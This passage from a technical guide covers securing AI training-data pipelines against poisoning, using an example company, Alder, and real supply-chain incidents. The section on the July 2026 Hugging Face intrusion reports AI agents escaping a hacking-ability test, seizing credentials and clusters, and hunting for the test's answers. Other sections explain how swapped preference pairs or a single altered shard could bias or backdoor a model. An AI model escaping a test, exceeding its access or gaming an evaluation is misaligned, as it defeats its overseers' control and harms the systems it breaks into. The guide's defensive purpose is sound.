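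If Alder cleaned its whole corpus again every week and locked each result for a year, it would have to pay to store 52 copies, so it locks only the versions it approves for training. Compliance mode also prevents Alder from undoing mistakes until the lock expires. If customer feedback were locked this way, Alder couldn't delete a comment containing a home address when a customer asked. Alder therefore uses compliance mode for the web corpus, which its staff have screened for personal details, and governance mode for customer feedback.

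Logs can show who replaced a file, as long as that person can't edit the logs. Alder sends its storage logs to a separate cloud account, which its security lead runs and its storage administrators can't access. Detailed logging can be expensive on a busy bucket, and someone has to read the logs. Hawkins suggests searching for an account that lists models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. This search would be useless for Alder's working data, because the cleaning program reads and rewrites files every night, but it suits finished shards, which Alder doesn't expect anyone to replace.

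### Checking the data again when training reads it

Alder used to check the hash of each purchased file when it arrived. If a file passes the check and training reads it three weeks later, anyone with write access can replace it in between. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Aqua describes an attack that depends on this gap. CloudFormation, an AWS service, builds computer systems from template files stored in a bucket. An intruder who can write to that bucket runs a program that watches for new templates. When an employee uploads one, the program alters it before CloudFormation finishes reading it, adding an instruction that creates an administrator account. CloudFormation then builds the system from the altered template, even if the employee reviewed the original.

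Training leaves a much longer gap. In a run as long as Olmo 3's 47 days, a check on the first day would not protect a shard that the program fetched from storage on the fortieth. A run that crashes and restarts may also fetch shards it has already read.

The check has to cover the same bytes the model trains on. If a script verifies a shard in the bucket and the training program then downloads it again, someone could replace it between the two downloads. Alder copies each shard to a disk on the training machine, computes the hash of that copy, and trains from it only if the hash matches. No other machine can write to the disk. Hashing the local copy also detects changes made by the copying service, which a lock on the bucket can't detect.

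Checking the hashes takes little extra computation. If the tokenized corpus takes up 4 terabytes and one processor core can hash 500 megabytes a second, one core would need a little over two hours, and several cores can share the job. Checking is harder for programs that read small pieces from random places in a shard without downloading all of it, because a hash of the whole file can't verify one piece. The developer has to record a separate hash for each block instead. In either case, the expected hashes must come from a source the intruder can't alter, such as a signed manifest.

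### A permission table for Alder

Alder keeps incoming, working and approved data in separate buckets. A release job copies finished shards from the working bucket to the approved one, locks them, and records their version identifiers and hashes outside the storage system. The job runs only after two employees approve it. In the table, "add" means uploading a file. If the name already exists, versioning keeps the old file.

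| Who or what | Incoming data | Working data | Approved data | Storage logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Add | None | None | None |
| Labelling company | Add to one folder, through a one-hour link | None | None | None |
| Cleaning and tokenizing jobs | Read | Read and add | None | None |
| Release job | None | Read | Add and lock | None |
| Training machines | None | None | Read | None |
| Three data engineers | Read | Read | Read | None |
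| Two storage administrators | Change permissions | Change permissions | Change permissions, but not shorten compliance locks | None |
| Security lead | None | None | None | Read |

Eight of Alder's ten administrators turned out not to need their access. The data engineers can no longer correct a shard by hand. If they find a mistake in approved data, they have to fix the cleaning code, run it again and ask for a new release, which takes most of a day.

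To test the table, Alder considers what an intruder could do with the access in each row. Someone who steals the labelling company's link has an hour to upload bad answers, but can't remove earlier deliveries. Someone who uses a notebook password to reach a training machine can copy the approved data but can't change it in storage. That intruder could still tamper with the training program, including its hash check, so Alder repeats the check on a second machine and compares the results.

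A dishonest administrator could grant himself permission to upload a new version of shard 412. The training program would still load the recorded version, and the permission change would appear in a log that he can't edit. He could also destroy the data by closing the AWS account, so Alder keeps a backup with a different owner.

The controls in the table protect least against an intruder on a cleaning machine, because the cleaning job must be able to rewrite the working data. If the job writes poisoned text, the two employees may approve the release without noticing, and the lock will then preserve the poisoned version for a year.

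## Securing the programs that clean and transform data

Alder's cleaning job is more exposed than other parts of the pipeline because it opens PDFs and web pages written by strangers, reads them with third-party packages, and can write the result into Alder's working data. A storage service holds a malicious PDF without interpreting it, and the training machines can read the approved data but not change it.

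An attacker can take over a processing program by sending it a file that makes it run code, or by tampering with a package it depends on. In 2026, both happened to companies that handle AI training data. Nobody has reported that training data was altered in either case, but the intruders gained access that could have let them alter it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

When someone publishes a dataset on Hugging Face, programs called workers open it, for example to show its first rows on the website. In July 2026, a group of AI agents running on OpenAI models published datasets that made some of these workers reveal secrets and run commands. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for its answers.

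Hugging Face said in its first notice, on July 16, that a malicious dataset had used two code-execution paths. On July 27, the company corrected this in a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). One path only exposed files and the other ran code, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI describes the sequence in a technical report. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. The next day an agent published a dataset containing a file in HDF5, a scientific format that lets a file keep part of its contents in other files. The file referred to files on the worker's disk, so the worker opened them and returned its own credentials as if they were data. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could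 refer to, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that the restriction didn't cover local files.

Later that day, agents ran commands on a worker through a file that describes how to load a dataset, because the loader treated some of the file's text as code. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one production machine. They also found credentials and used them to enter several clusters (groups of machines that share work). One stolen credential worked on more than one cluster because, according to noze, a set-up error had given a shared account administrator rights. Several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody connected the warnings in time. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13.

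Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Nearly 5,000 of these date from July 9 and 10, before the agents got into its production systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 failed. Descriptions of the attack's length also vary, depending on whether they count the time the agents spent outside Hugging Face. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of them.

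The agents were trying to copy test answers. Hugging Face found that they had opened customer content in five datasets that seemed to contain such answers, and it found no other customer content that they had opened. But the agents also gained the ability to make changes.

| System | Access the agents had | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and models | 14 users' credentials with write access | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering; agents did use public datasets to pass commands and store stolen data |
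| Database behind the dataset service | Read | No write from the machines Hugging Face examined |
| Private source code | Read and write | Agents changed one repository in a draft that nobody merged |
| Published packages and container images | Possible route through the source code | None; the hashes match the expected ones |
| Computing clusters | Administrator rights on at least one | Agents started new containers with extensive privileges |

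The published accounts differ on whether the source code was changed. noze says that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches, while OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository and set off an automated job there. Dubach makes the narrower claim that no unauthorised change shipped, which is consistent with OpenAI's account.

The same access might have let an intruder poison data. The security company Elastic describes the affected machines as conversion workers, which write a new copy of a dataset in another format. Someone who controlled one could alter the copy and leave the original unchanged. No account of the incident reports that this happened.

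Hugging Face closed both paths, rebuilt the machines and replaced the credentials. It considered the weaknesses familiar. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and Alder had three of these four weaknesses.

### Clusters that accept anyone's commands

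An attacker can run code without a malicious file if the processing system accepts code from anyone who can reach it. Ray, which Alder uses for deduplication, runs whatever code a user submits as a job. For years it had no login for submitting jobs, because its developers expected customers to keep it on a private network.

Many customers left their Ray clusters exposed. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over these clusters for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and collected database passwords and access tokens. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that Ray's lack of a login was a flaw.

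In November 2025 Oligo described a successor, ShadowRay 2.0, in which hijacked clusters automatically searched for others to attack. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but didn't find that all of them had been hijacked. In both campaigns, attackers used the clusters mainly for computing power and theft. An attacker who controls a cluster that cleans text could also rewrite the text, but Oligo documented no case of poisoned training data.

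Ray now has an optional token-based login. Alder turns it on and tries to reach its cluster from outside the office. The control page opens because an engineer made it public to work from home for a week and never reversed the change.

### Malicious packages, from torchtriton to LiteLLM

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. PyTorch, a popular library for training models, kept a genuine package of that name in its own repository, but the installer, pip, gave priority to the one on PyPI. People who used pip to install PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the attacker's package, which copied login keys and other files from their machines. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected. PyTorch renamed its package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

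The attackers in the LiteLLM case published malicious versions of the real package. LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. A data team might use it to have a model rate web pages or draft sample answers.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give the company's explanation in *Security Townhall Updates*. LiteLLM's automated build system always ran the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release process, where it could read long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. On March 24, 2026, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 without going through the source repository, so anyone who read the public code would have found nothing wrong.

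According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to the attackers. NHS Digital warned that the code could run every time Python started, even in a program that never used LiteLLM. The code could therefore have stolen a cleaning job's storage credentials just because someone had installed LiteLLM on the same machine.

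### Reconciling the dates and victim counts

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and the times in the NHS Digital alert are almost three hours apart.

The 40-minute figure is almost certainly too short. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every installation used the newest version. Over 152 minutes, the normal rate gives about 258,000 installations. The malicious downloads would be 46% of those, which is consistent with PyPI's inference that 40–50% of installations were unpinned.

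Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the LiteLLM attack to March 24 and malicious versions of another package, telnyx, to March 27. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives March 27 for the LiteLLM attack, which seems to be a confusion with the related telnyx attack. Anyone checking old job records for LiteLLM should use the period LiteLLM recommends, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC on March 24, which runs until PyPI had deleted the files.

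The count of 119,000 malicious downloads can overstate the number of victims, because one company's automated jobs can download a package hundreds of times. The AI-written summary in an OECD incident-database entry, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, gives figures of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of malicious downloads. It may include pipelines that could have installed the malicious versions but didn't. Copies saved in companies' own package stores might also explain part of the gap.

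### What the attackers took from Mercor

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other specialists to create training data for companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, but it was unclear how the gang had obtained it.

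According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the attackers stole about four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The stolen data may include personal details of more than 40,000 people. The attackers may also have learned how Mercor's customers select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

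Both articles report theft, but neither reports that anyone altered training data or checked for alterations. The malicious code collected cloud keys and database passwords, some of which may have allowed writing as well as reading. A customer of Mercor would therefore want to know which stolen credentials could be used to change a dataset awaiting delivery, and to compare recent deliveries with copies saved before March 24.

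Alder asks its own labelling company whether any of its machines installed LiteLLM that day. The company can't tell, because its jobs install the latest packages each time they run and keep no record of the versions.

### Using formats that can't carry code

The easiest protection is to stop opening files that can contain programs. Alder's 5,000 hand-rated pages are in a pickle file in the shared folder. Anyone with access to that folder could replace the file with one that runs commands on the machine that trains the quality classifier. To prevent this, Alder converts the pages to JSON Lines, a text format with one record per line. It uses Parquet, a compact format for tables, for larger datasets, and stores the classifier's weights in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their labels.

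Alder converts the old pickle file on a spare machine with no network connection, since converting it means opening it one last time.

A file format can have dangerous features even if it contains no code. The HDF5 file that exposed Hugging Face's credentials contained only references to other files. Alder's loaders therefore reject files that refer to anything outside themselves and read configuration files as plain text, without evaluating any part as code.

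Even a simple file can exploit a mistake in the program that reads it. OpenAI reports that an agent used another HDF5 file to make a worker return part of its memory that should have stayed private. Alder also can't choose the format of everything it collects. Boiler manufacturers, for example, publish their manuals as PDFs, and programs that read this complicated format have a long history of such mistakes.

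### Isolating the machines that open untrusted files

Alder assumes that a malicious PDF will sooner or later take control of the program that opens it, so it limits what that program can reach. It splits the work between a coordinator, which has storage credentials but never interprets a file, and temporary virtual machines, which interpret files but have no credentials:

1. The coordinator copies a batch of PDFs to the disk of a new virtual machine.
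2. The virtual machine, which has no network connection, extracts the text and saves it to the same disk.
3. The coordinator checks that the output is valid JSON Lines of a plausible size and uploads it to the working bucket.
4. The coordinator deletes the virtual machine.

This design would have blocked much of what happened at Hugging Face. The worker would have held no secrets for a file to expose. The agents also controlled the workers with a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds, which requires a network connection. A list of banned websites would have been less effective because, as noze notes, the agents communicated through public services with good reputations.

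Some jobs need a network. Alder's deduplication machines have to exchange data, so Alder lets them connect only to one another and to its own storage. It also blocks them from the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a program can get the credentials of the machine it runs on. The OpenAI agents obtained credentials this way at Hugging Face, which blocked its containers from the service after the attack.

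Containers are a lighter alternative to virtual machines, but containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system. At Hugging Face, agents got from a worker's container to the machine running it, though they used excessive permissions to do so. Alder uses virtual machines for PDFs and containers for later steps, which read only plain text.

Isolation protects other systems better than it protects the data inside the virtual machine. A malicious PDF could still rewrite the text of every other PDF in its batch. Alder therefore processes each of its 300 manufacturers' sites in a separate virtual machine, which prevents a file from one manufacturer from altering another's manuals. Each machine takes 30 seconds to start, which adds two and a half hours of machine time a week. Common Crawl has far too many sites to do this, so Alder accepts that a malicious page there could affect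 others in its batch.

Deduplication has to compare documents from every source, so Alder can't separate it by site, but Alder can watch for unusual behaviour. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends an alert whenever a data-processing program starts a command shell or a download tool. Alder's cleaning jobs start the same few programs every night, so this alert should produce few false alarms.

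### Pinning packages and waiting before updates

A virtual machine without a network connection can't install packages while it works. Alder therefore prepares a container image in advance, a file holding a program and all its packages, and runs that exact image on every cleaning machine. Before building the image, Alder has to decide which version of each package to trust.

Pinning would have protected a company that already had a good version of LiteLLM. LiteLLM says customers who ran its official container image were safe because the image pins its dependencies. But a list of version numbers isn't enough, so PyPI recommends a lock file, which also records each package's hash. It warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce one.

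The lock file has to include indirect dependencies. Alder's engineers never chose to install LiteLLM, but a tool they use to rate pages installs it through another package. The engineers should also pin the tools that check and build the software, since the attack on LiteLLM began with an unpinned security scanner.

Pinning offers no protection if the pinned version is malicious. If Alder had updated its lock file at noon UTC on March 24, the file could have recorded the hash of a malicious release, and every later check would have passed. PyPI therefore recommends also setting a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have kept Alder from installing the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, because PyPI quarantined both within four hours.

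Three days wouldn't always be enough. The fake torchtriton was available for about five days, and more than a month passed before Freund found the XZ backdoor. A longer wait would catch more attacks, but it would also delay security fixes, which arrive as new releases too. Alder waits seven days for ordinary updates. Its security lead can shorten the wait for an urgent fix after comparing the package with its public source code. That comparison would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases.

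### Repeating some of the work on another system

Isolation and pinning make a cleaning machine harder to take over, but they don't detect a takeover. To detect one, Alder adopts SolarWinds' method of repeating the work on a second system and comparing the results. Alder runs its second system in another cloud account, so an intruder would have to break into both accounts to make the hashes of the results match.

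Both systems use the same container image, so comparing their outputs would not reveal a malicious package that altered boiler pressures in the same way on each. Alder could build the second image from older package versions to expose a recent malicious release, but it would then have to investigate every harmless difference between versions. It uses older versions this way only when it updates an important package, and runs the comparison on a few hundred documents that an employee can check by eye.

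Repeating all the processing would double the bill, so Alder considers repeating only a sample. If an intruder had altered 100 of the web corpus's 10,000 shards and Alder reprocessed 100 shards chosen at random, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one altered shard. If the intruder had altered only one shard, which could be enough to plant a backdoor, the chance would be 1%. Sampling is useful against a compromised machine that alters much of what it processes, but it would probably miss an intruder careful enough to alter very few shards.

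Alder reprocesses all its fine-tuning and preference data, which takes only minutes, and a sample of 100 shards from the web corpus. It chooses the sample after the main system has recorded its hashes, because an intruder who knew the choice beforehand could tamper only with other shards.

Runs that nobody has tampered with can also produce different hashes. If most comparisons fail for harmless reasons, employees will stop investigating the failures, so Alder looks for the common causes of harmless mismatches before it relies on the check.

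| Cause | How the output differs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Machines finish in a different order, so the same documents appear in a different sequence | Sort documents by identifier before hashing |
| Deduplication | Each run keeps a different copy of the same page | Apply a fixed rule, such as keeping the copy with the lowest identifier |
| Random choices | Each run samples different documents | Save and reuse the seed, the number that determines the random sequence |
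| Compression | The file includes the time of its creation, or a new compression program packs the same text differently | Hash the uncompressed text |
| Software versions | A new text extractor reads a table differently | Use the same container image |
| Processor arithmetic | Quality scores differ slightly, so a page near the cut-off passes in only one run | Save the first run's scores, check that the second run's are close, and apply the cut-off to the saved scores |
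| Outside information | The blocklist changes between runs, or an online language model gives a different rating | Save the blocklist and the model's answers with the job |

If Alder reuses an online model's saved ratings, the second run checks how the cleaning program used them but not whether they were genuine. Ratings that someone changed beforehand would therefore pass the check. Alder can ask the model to rate a few hundred pages again, but can expect the new ratings to match the saved ones only roughly.

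Alder also records a hash for each document, so that when two shards differ, an engineer can find the documents responsible. In the first test, 83 of the 100 shards don't match. After Alder sorts the documents, only four still differ. Three of these contain pages whose quality scores are almost exactly at the cut-off. In the fourth, the main system's output is missing a boiler manual because the PDF reader ran out of memory and skipped the file without reporting an error.

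## Publishing and fetching datasets through shared hubs

Running the cleaning code twice can't reveal a change that someone made before Alder downloaded the data. Alder's preference data comes from Hugging Face, where two maintainers publish 12,000 pairs of answers about heating repairs. Alder's script has always fetched their latest upload.

### Names, branches and revisions

A dataset's name on Hugging Face combines the account that owns it with a title, such as heatlab/boiler-preferences for the set Alder uses. The name refers to a repository managed by Git, a program that records the history of a group of files. Whenever a maintainer uploads a change, Git saves a new revision, or commit, and labels it with a 40-character hash that depends on the files and the revisions before it. For a large file, the revision contains only a pointer to separate storage. Users can verify the file with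 the information in the pointer, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*.

A branch is a label that moves to each new revision a maintainer adds to it. A tag, such as "v1.2", normally stays on one revision, but someone with write access can delete it and recreate it on another. According to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, a user who asks for a dataset by name alone gets the "main" branch. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* states that a user can instead request a branch, a tag or a commit hash, but must give the hash in full.

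Suppose Alder downloads the preference data on Monday for a trial run. On Wednesday night, someone who has stolen a maintainer's token uploads a version with the preferred answer swapped in 40 pairs, to make a model trained on it favour skipping a gas-leak test. The file still has 12,000 rows and opens normally. On Thursday, Alder starts the real training run with the same script.

| What the script asks for | Monday's result | Thursday's result |
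|---|---|---|
| The name alone | Revision 4f1c… | Revision 9b07…, with 40 swapped pairs |
| The branch "main" | Revision 4f1c… | Revision 9b07…, with 40 swapped pairs |
| The tag "v1.2" | Revision 4f1c… | Revision 4f1c…, unless the thief moved the tag |
| The full hash of revision 4f1c… | Revision 4f1c… | Revision 4f1c… |

Forty pairs is twice Alder's threshold for preference data. Pinning the request to the full hash prevents the swap, because the thief can't in practice put different files under the same hash. Alder adds the hash to its script. Its old download folders have the hash of the revision received in their names, so Alder also works out which revisions three of its earlier models used.

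Pinning a revision matters even more when a program streams a dataset, reading it over the network during training without saving a copy. Without a pinned revision, a run that crashes and restarts two days later can finish on different data.

Some data on the hub can't be pinned. In March 2026, Hugging Face introduced storage buckets for files that change often (Hugging Face, 2026). Buckets keep no history, so a new file overwrites the old one and a deleted file can't be recovered (Hugging Face, *Storage Buckets*). The company recommends repositories for finished datasets, but the same loading function reads from both repositories and buckets. If the maintainers moved their data to a bucket, Alder would have to rely on its own copy and hashes.

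### A stolen publisher token

In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub for access tokens that people had left in public code. Lanyado (2023) reports in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that 1,681 of them still worked. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those gave write access to organisations. Lasso could have changed 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

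To prove its access, the team created a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation. The team didn't report changing any dataset, so the study demonstrated access but not poisoning. Lasso warned the tokens' owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled the tokens the same day. Hugging Face also fixed a flaw that had let people read private models with a type of token it had supposedly retired.

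Those fixes dealt with the tokens of 2023, but people have leaked more since, as Truffle Security's scan and the July 2026 intrusion showed.

Hugging Face announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) that automated build systems can now publish to its repositories with temporary tokens instead of stored ones. According to its *Trusted Publishers*, a leaked temporary token gives access to one repository for about an hour, whereas a personal token works until someone cancels it. Large organisations can also create accounts for their programs and limit each one's permissions, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026).

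None of this cancels old tokens. Alder asks its two maintainers how they publish. Both upload from their laptops with personal tokens they created in 2024, and one hadn't realised that hers could also change every other dataset she owns.

### A name that changes hands

An attacker doesn't need a token if the trusted account no longer exists. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name again. The new owner could then recreate a deleted model's full name, and every program that still requested that name would receive the new owner's files.

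The danger is harder to notice if the owner transferred the model before deleting the account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model under its old name, that model takes priority over the redirect.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. They registered abandoned names that the services still listed and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim.

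The tests covered only models. The method would probably work for datasets too, because dataset names have the same form as model names and belong to the same accounts.

Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose original account has disappeared. This protects people who deploy through Vertex AI but not those who download directly from the hub. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Alder has seen no evidence of a later fix, so it assumes that strangers can still claim deleted names. Inactive accounts seem safer, because Hugging Face neither removes them nor transfers their names, according to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username* that apparently came from its staff.

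To prevent some reuse of names, GitHub permanently retires the old name of any public repository that was cloned more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed their account, according to GitHub's *Username reference*. A similar rule for datasets would protect popular ones but few others. Of the 2,406 datasets examined in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 1,752 had no more than 10 downloads. Taking over one of those names would harm few people, but a company with a specialised model might be among them.

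*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deletions of Hugging Face's hosted apps in 30 days. Nine websites still embedded deleted apps that an attacker could have replaced by registering a conflicting name.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching code for every hub name, including names in comments and default settings. Alder finds 11 names. One leads to an error page because its owner deleted the account. Another redirects to a different account, and the old account no longer exists. The script works today, but it would fetch a stranger's data if someone registered the old name. Alder deletes the first reference and replaces the second with the new name and a pinned revision.

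### A hijacked conversion service

A hub's own tools can also deliver altered files. Hugging Face offered a service that converted models from pickle, the format whose files can run commands, to the safer safetensors. Anyone could submit any public model. An official bot then sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service had to open each pickle file to convert it. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the security company used a malicious model to run code inside the live service in 2024. The access token for the service's bot was stored in the same environment. An attacker could have copied it and sent pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site. HiddenLayer confirmed that the service could contact an outside server, but it didn't take the token.

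HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and showed that an attacker's changes to its code could persist from one user to the next, so an attacker could have altered models that other people submitted later. The models' owners would have had little reason to be suspicious, since the bot had made 42,657 contributions and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. They also couldn't have spotted a changed model by reading its weights.

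Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, had already listed this weakness, code execution in the conversion tool, among its findings. HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing but doesn't report what the company changed.

Hubs still convert files automatically in 2026, and the July intrusion began on machines that process datasets. A converted copy has a different hash from the original even when nobody has tampered with it, so Alder can't verify the copy by comparing hashes. Instead, Alder downloads the maintainers' original upload and converts it, if needed, on its own isolated machines.

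### An unofficial mirror

A mirror is a copy of a hub at another address. People may use one because the original is slow or blocked. Hugging Face's download library lets users change the address it contacts, so one line in a settings file can send every request to a mirror without any change to the code that names the dataset.

Programmers can easily use a mirror by accident. One unofficial copy of Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints*, a guide for programmers, gives its own address as the base for every request. A programmer who followed it would send requests to whoever runs the copy, and might include an access token. The copy may be a harmless automatic relay, but its operator could alter the data or keep the token.

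Pinning alone doesn't protect Alder here, because a mirror's operator can return any file when asked for revision 4f1c…. Alder will notice only if a program checks the file's contents. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists a command that verifies the checksums of a downloaded repository. Alder has to get the expected checksums from the official hub or from an earlier copy it trusts, because the mirror's operator could also alter any checksums the mirror provides.

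This risk is inferred from how downloads work rather than from a demonstrated attack. Hugging Face can't fix a mirror it doesn't run, so users have to protect themselves. Alder searches its settings files and finds a mirror's address on the machine that downloads public test questions. An engineer had copied it from an online tutorial. Alder removes the address and configures the network so that the machine can reach only the official hub.

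### Copies that outlast the correction

Suppose the maintainers notice the 40 swapped pairs on Friday and restore the correct file. Anyone who downloads the dataset by name now gets the correct data. But by then, another user has merged Thursday's version into a larger collection of engineering advice, and someone else has translated that collection into German. The collection and its translation still contain the swapped pairs.

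A single command can copy a dataset's large files from a repository into another user's bucket. Even very large files take moments to copy, because the hub transfers only references to the stored content. Copies can last for years without anyone checking them.

Copies of a dataset are much harder to find than to make. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* could identify only 68 links between its 2,406 datasets, probably more because of poor records than a lack of copying. *OpenDataArena* (2025) notes that information about a dataset's origins is usually scattered across papers, hub pages and blogs. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), which traced the ancestry of 83 datasets used after pretraining, found that some descriptions name a source without explaining what the publisher did to it.

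Hashes match only exact copies. A search for the hash of the altered file would miss the merged collection, because merging produces a different file. Hashing each record separately would find the 40 pairs there if the merge left their text unchanged, but it would miss the German translation. *Tracing the Roots* has a separate category for datasets with questions reworded from earlier ones, and record hashes would miss those too.

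*OpenDataArena* automates part of the search. Its software reads a dataset's documentation, identifies the datasets it came from, and repeats the process for each of those. A publisher who has withdrawn a dataset needs to find the datasets derived from it. The publisher would have to trace the ancestry of every dataset on the hub, and would still miss any whose documentation omits the link.

Alder reads in the description of its preference data that the pairs are "based on" two public datasets. The maintainers tell Alder which two, but they don't remember which revisions they used. Alder adds both datasets to its inventory and treats their maintainers as people who could have changed its data.

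### Warning people who already have the data

Neither Hugging Face's download guide nor its *Repository Settings* describes any notice to people who downloaded a dataset that its publisher later withdrew. The company may still be able to reach some of them, because the loading function by default sends the user's saved token with each request, which identifies the account. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face promised to contact any affected parties directly.

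A hub that emailed every account it could identify would still miss many users. People can download public datasets without logging in. A company may also download a dataset once and pass it to 30 employees, none of whom would appear in the hub's records. People who downloaded the merged collection or the German translation may never have visited the original dataset's page.

Publishers can prepare for this by gating a dataset, requiring people to share their username and email address before they download it. The publisher then has a list of people to warn. Gating is less convenient for users, and the list omits people who get the data from a copy.

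Many publishers instead post corrections and leave users to find them. *MatPROV* (2025), a dataset about how scientists make materials, is an example. Its maintainers promise to publish errata on Hugging Face and GitHub when needed and to keep old versions available. Users can also report problems in a dataset's public discussions, unless the owner has switched them off.

Alder gives its two maintainers a shared email address for warnings. It also writes a script that checks the hub every day for a new revision or a notice on the dataset's page, and checks whether the revision Alder uses is still there.

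### What a pinned user misses

Pinning protects Alder from later tampering but also keeps it from getting later corrections. If the maintainers correct 300 pairs that give the wrong pressure for a boiler, people who request the dataset by name will get the corrections the next day. Alder will keep training on the wrong pressures until someone changes the pin.

A user can also pin a bad revision. Git keeps old revisions unless someone rewrites the history, so Friday's correction doesn't remove Thursday's version from the hub. A company that pinned its download to Thursday's version would keep receiving the 40 swapped pairs.

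The result of a pinned request depends on what has happened to the dataset since the user chose the pin.

| What happened after Alder pinned a good revision | Request by name | Pinned request |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a maintainer's token to upload altered data | Altered data | Good data, or an error if the thief erased the old revision |
| The maintainers accepted a malicious pull request | Altered data | Good data |
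| The owner deleted the account and a stranger registered the name | The stranger's data | An error, or good data if the stranger copied the old history |
| A settings file sent Alder's requests to a dishonest mirror | Whatever the mirror returns | Whatever the mirror returns, unless Alder checks the hashes itself |
| The maintainers corrected a mistake | Corrected data | The old mistake |

Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a pin can be enforced only if the registry cannot rewrite its history or the user has a local copy. Owners on Hugging Face can rewrite a repository's history, so Alder copies the pinned revision into its own locked storage. Training then no longer depends on the hub, but Alder could miss a useful warning. If the maintainers erased a revision because it was poisoned, a script that downloaded it each time would fail, while one that read Alder's copy would keep running.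 The daily script therefore checks that the revision still exists on the hub.

When a new revision appears, Alder waits seven days, as it does for software packages, and then compares the new data with the pinned version. An employee reads the changed pairs before Alder moves the pin. If the maintainers announce an urgent correction, Alder skips the wait but still reads the changes.

Comparing versions is much more effective than reading a random sample. If 40 of the 12,000 pairs were bad, an employee who read 200 at random would have about a 49% chance of seeing any of them. A comparison with a good earlier version would list all 40. Comparison can't reveal pairs that were already bad in the version Alder first pinned, so Alder has an employee read that version in full, which takes nearly three weeks.

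The next revision changes 9,400 pairs, because a maintainer has replaced all the curly quotation marks with straight ones. Alder adjusts its script to ignore such punctuation, which leaves 27 pairs to read. In two of them, the revision reverses which answer is marked as better. Alder asks the maintainers about both, and they explain that a heating engineer had reported the old answers as wrong.

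## Signing datasets and recording how they were made

Alder's training program now compares each shard with a list of approved hashes, so Alder needs to sign the list to protect it from an intruder. Signed records of each processing step also let Alder check how it made the shards.

### Combining the hashes in a Merkle tree

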